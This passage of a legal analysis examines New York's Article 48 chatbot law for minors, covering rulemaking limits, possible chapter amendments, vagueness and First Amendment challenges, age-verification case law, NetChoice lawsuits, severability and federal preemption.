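- how an operator can show by testing that its support bot is "unable" to leave its topic;
- whether such a bot may refer a suicidal customer to a crisis line;
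- whether a session ends when the user closes a chat or when she logs out.

She could not declare that ChatGPT falls outside the definition, because a regulation may fill in a statute's details but not contradict it.

A new exemption for tutoring would also be risky. In Boreali v. Axelrod (1987), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, struck down indoor smoking rules that a state health council had written after legislators failed to agree on rules of their own. The council had made exceptions for bars, convention centres and other businesses, and the court objected that weighing health against economic cost was the legislature's job. An attorney general who exempted tutors because they do more good than harm would be making a similar choice. It would be safer for her to interpret the existing words "research or technical assistance" broadly, although algebra lessons don't fit them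 easily.

The attorney general's other rulemaking power can only make the law stricter. Section 1800(8)(h) lets her add design features to the list of unsafe ones. The Business Council of New York State complained that the equivalent power in an earlier draft had "no legislative guardrails" and would subject companies to constantly changing requirements. That overstates the problem in the signed text, which lets her add only features that simulate companionship or an interpersonal relationship, or are deceptive as to minors. But "simulates companionship" is a loose phrase, and a company designing a chatbot today cannot know how a future attorney general will interpret it.

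The bill's last section allowed rulemaking to begin as soon as Hochul signed. Two days later, Bot Mutiny found no regulation under the article. New York agencies must normally publish a proposed rule at least 60 days before adopting it, so a rule proposed after the first days of November cannot be final by 1 January except through an emergency procedure. The attorney general took two years to write the age-checking rules for social media. Operators will probably have to start complying without an official interpretation of "ongoing" or "session".

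The attorney general can also narrow the law in practice by suing only the operators that worry her most, or by publishing informal guidance about her priorities. Neither would protect a tutoring firm for long, because a successor could enforce the same words differently.

### Chapter amendments

*New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, a June update from the bill-tracking firm MultiState, noted that the governor can use "chapter amendments" to alter a law's language even after the legislature has adjourned. Under this unusual process, the governor tells the sponsors what changes she wants in return for signing a bill that both houses have passed. If they agree, she signs the bill as it passed, and the legislature makes the changes in a separate bill the following year.

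Hochul did this in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she proposed replacing the entire text with the wording of a weaker California law, and legislators then negotiated some stricter measures back in. Bloomberg Law's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the two sides reached agreement on the day she signed. Their revised terms included a new state office that developers must register with. Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025) cited a New York Times report that she signed the original bill on the understanding that lawmakers would make her changes the next year.

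She could have asked for California's definition of a companion chatbot in the same way. It is unclear whether she got a promise of any changes to Article 48. Levy and LaCasse both covered the signing without mentioning one. But Bot Mutiny reported that the Senate's web page for the bill lists an approval memorandum, which the site had not read, and warned that the memorandum might change the law's start date.

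New York governors often use approval memoranda to record an agreed chapter amendment. An agreement to postpone the law would also explain why one news report gave 1 June 2027 as the start date. But a governor may write a memorandum only to explain why she approves of a bill, and the reporter may have made a mistake. A delay would not change the definition. The legislature does not return until January, so unless it held a special session, Article 48 would take effect as written even if everyone had already agreed to amend it.

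If Hochul made no agreement in October, she gave up her best means of getting one, the threat of a veto. An ordinary amendment in 2027 would have to pass two houses that approved the bill unanimously in June. The industry's best chance may be an exemption for educational tools, because legislators could grant it without reopening the question of whether the definition should cover ChatGPT. They already made a similar concession in the last print of the bill, which exempted some research tools.

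### Vagueness

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loosely worded that officials can enforce it however they like. A law can be broad without being vague, just as most drivers will understand a sign that bans all vehicles from a park. The definition of a covered AI companion is broad and unclear in borderline cases, but it applies to ChatGPT clearly enough that OpenAI would have trouble claiming it had no warning.

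A vagueness challenge would be stronger against the unsafe features, whose loose wording both Tech:NYC and Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum have criticised. The Business Council called the provision on engagement "vague and circular", since an operator cannot easily tell whether a reply optimises engagement or is simply helpful. "Flattery" and "matters personal to the user" seem especially open to challenge, because two careful readers could disagree about whether a conversation contains either.

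Article 48 treats outputs as deceptive if they have "the capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors". This wording is safer than it sounds because a judge would have earlier decisions to apply. New York courts have used very similar phrases in consumer fraud cases for decades.

Courts are fairly tolerant of imprecise business regulations that carry only civil penalties, but they demand more precision when a law restricts speech. Much of the vagueness argument therefore depends on whether a chatbot's replies are speech.

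### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

The best-known ruling on this point is Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following long conversations with its characters. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway declined, writing that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The decision does not bind any judge in New York, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review it.

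The argument against free-speech protection for ChatGPT's answers is that nobody at OpenAI chooses the sentence sent to a particular student. On this view, the sentence is calculated by a computer, which has no right to free speech. OpenAI could reply that its staff decide in detail how ChatGPT should talk, much as an editor sets a magazine's style. It could also rely on its users' interest in reading the answers, regardless of who or what wrote them. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about which posts to display can be expressive, but it left open how this would apply to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

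Users' interest in what they can read seems the stronger basis for First Amendment protection. A state that forbade chatbots to criticise the governor would plainly be interfering with that interest, and it would be strange if the First Amendment did not apply. A court could accept this and still uphold most of Article 48.

The court would then decide how closely to examine the law. Courts apply their toughest test, strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Such a law survives only if the state has a compelling reason for it and no less restrictive way to achieve the same end. Parts of Article 48, such as the rule on personal opinions, depend on content.

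In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Supreme Court applied this test to a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that children have speech rights too, and it struck the ban down partly because the state's studies showed a correlation between the games and aggression but not that the games caused it. New York would face a similar difficulty defending its rules on flattery and opinions, because surveys show that many teenagers confide in chatbots but not that a chatbot's opinion of an essay harms anyone.

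The definition's breadth would weaken the state's case under strict scrutiny. The state's lawyers would have to explain why protecting children from dependence requires restricting compliments from a chatbot that discusses only recipes. They would also face the argument that a narrower law could protect the same children.

New York would answer that it regulates the design of a product without taking sides in any debate, and that much of the list concerns deception. The First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial speech, and a program that tells a child it is alive and loves her is arguably misleading her for profit. This defence fits the rules on simulated humanity well, but it hardly fits the rule on memory, which forbids a truthful and possibly useful reminder about an allergy.

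### Age checks after Paxton

Adults may also object, because they must prove their age to receive the restricted features. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (June 2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. It reasoned that a state may keep such material from children, and that adults have no right to see it without proving their age.

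The decision helps New York most with the feature on sexually explicit material, which resembles what Texas regulates, and much less with the other features. The court started from the premise that minors have no right to the regulated material, but no court has held that a sixteen-year-old has no right to hear a chatbot's opinion of her essay. If she has that right, New York cannot justify checking an adult's age merely as a way to keep the opinion from her.

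But Article 48 burdens adults less than the Texas law does. An adult who refuses New York's age check can still use ChatGPT, though without its flattery and long memory, while one who refuses the Texas check cannot enter the website. A judge might therefore consider New York's burden modest. The Business Council argued in May that the age checks raised serious constitutional, privacy and security concerns, and pointed out that neither Article 47 nor California's SB 243 required operators to check everyone. California has since moved closer to New York with Adam's Law, so a ruling that struck down New York's checks would also cast doubt on California's.

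### The lawsuits so far

No reported suit had challenged Article 48 by early December. Brinsa wrote a week after the signing that a court might eventually hear the industry's arguments, but a possible lawsuit was a poor basis for deciding what to release. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies that often challenges state laws on children's use of the internet, has been challenging two other New York statutes.

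NetChoice sued on 13 November over a law that requires warning labels on social media. Foster (2026), writing for the group in *NetChoice Sues New York*, says the law makes websites speak for the state. Later that month, NetChoice sued to block the SAFE for Kids Act. Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, reports that the group believes the act violates the First Amendment. The suit asks a federal judge to stop the act's rules before they take effect on 25 January, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026), on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com.

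The second suit matters to chatbot operators because Article 48 borrows its permitted age checks from the SAFE for Kids Act. Even if NetChoice won, operators would probably still have to check ages, because Article 48's temporary standard would continue to fill the gap. A minor complication is that a judge might bar the attorney general from enforcing the social media rules without cancelling them, and someone could then argue that the rules are technically still in effect. The judge's reasoning would matter more. If the judge held that age checks burden adults' speech too heavily, an operator could cite that ruling in a challenge to Article 48.

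Article 48's breadth would make it harder for a group to persuade a court to strike down the whole law. In Moody, the Supreme Court said that anyone challenging a whole law on First Amendment grounds must address its full range of applications and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. Article 48 covers products from virtual boyfriends to spreadsheet assistants, and conduct from encouraging suicide to mild praise. A tutoring firm would have an easier task if it challenged only the rules on flattery and memory as they apply to tutoring. But under the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in Trump v. CASA, a federal court would normally limit its order to the parties who sued, so other tutoring firms might remain bound.

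#### What would survive

If a court finds part of the article invalid, the act's severability clause keeps the rest in force. If a judge struck down the rule on flattery, for example, operators would still have to withhold the other eleven features from minors. The definition would still cover the same products, but they would face one fewer restriction.

The clause applies even to single sentences, so a court that found the first sentence of the definition unconstitutional might remove it and keep the second, which includes every AI companion as Article 47 defines the term. Article 48 would then cover roughly the products its name suggests.

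A court could strike the broader language and leave only the sentence about AI companions, but this is unlikely because judges usually strike down a prohibition, or one application of it, and leave definitions alone. The remaining sentence would also be awkward, because it says that the category "includes but is not limited to" AI companions, and nothing would be left to describe the other members. New York courts ask whether the legislature would have wanted the remainder to stand by itself. Opponents could argue that the sponsors deliberately wrote a wider law, while the state could argue that the sponsors would rather protect children from companion products alone than not protect them at all.

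Judges prefer to interpret a statute in a way that avoids a constitutional problem, so a state judge who feared that the broad reading of "companion" violated the First Amendment might be more inclined to adopt the narrow one. Federal judges have less freedom to narrow a state law, since they may do so only if the text readily allows it. A federal appeals court could instead ask New York's Court of Appeals what the definition means, but that would probably take many months, and the Court of Appeals might not choose the narrow reading.

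### Federal law

Congress can override state laws on chatbots, but the president cannot do so alone. In December 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and his advisers to draft a federal law that would displace many of those laws.

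The order's exception for child safety concerns the draft legislation, which is not supposed to displace state laws on that subject. The exception does not expressly forbid the task force to sue New York over Article 48. Such a suit would be politically awkward for an administration that had proposed to spare child safety laws, and it would still need a legal basis beyond the order. One possible basis is the rule that a state may not unduly burden interstate commerce, but Section 1805 weakens that claim by excluding users who are physically outside New York.

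Levy reported in October that Trump had warned states not to regulate AI and that Congress was doing little to regulate it itself. Earlier attempts to stop the states had failed, including a proposed moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. Companies still have a practical argument for a single national rule. LaCasse describes growing concern about a patchwork of state chatbot laws, and the Future of Privacy Forum calls the resulting compliance landscape "increasingly fragmented".

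A federal chatbot law's effect on Article 48 would depend on its wording. A federal minimum would let New York keep its stricter rules, while a uniform national standard could replace them. If Congress displaced state rules only for "companion chatbots" and defined them by their purpose, New York might lose the power to regulate virtual girlfriends but keep it for ChatGPT, which is nearly the opposite of what most people would expect from a law about AI companions.

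No law displacing Article 48 had passed by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the article takes effect, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.
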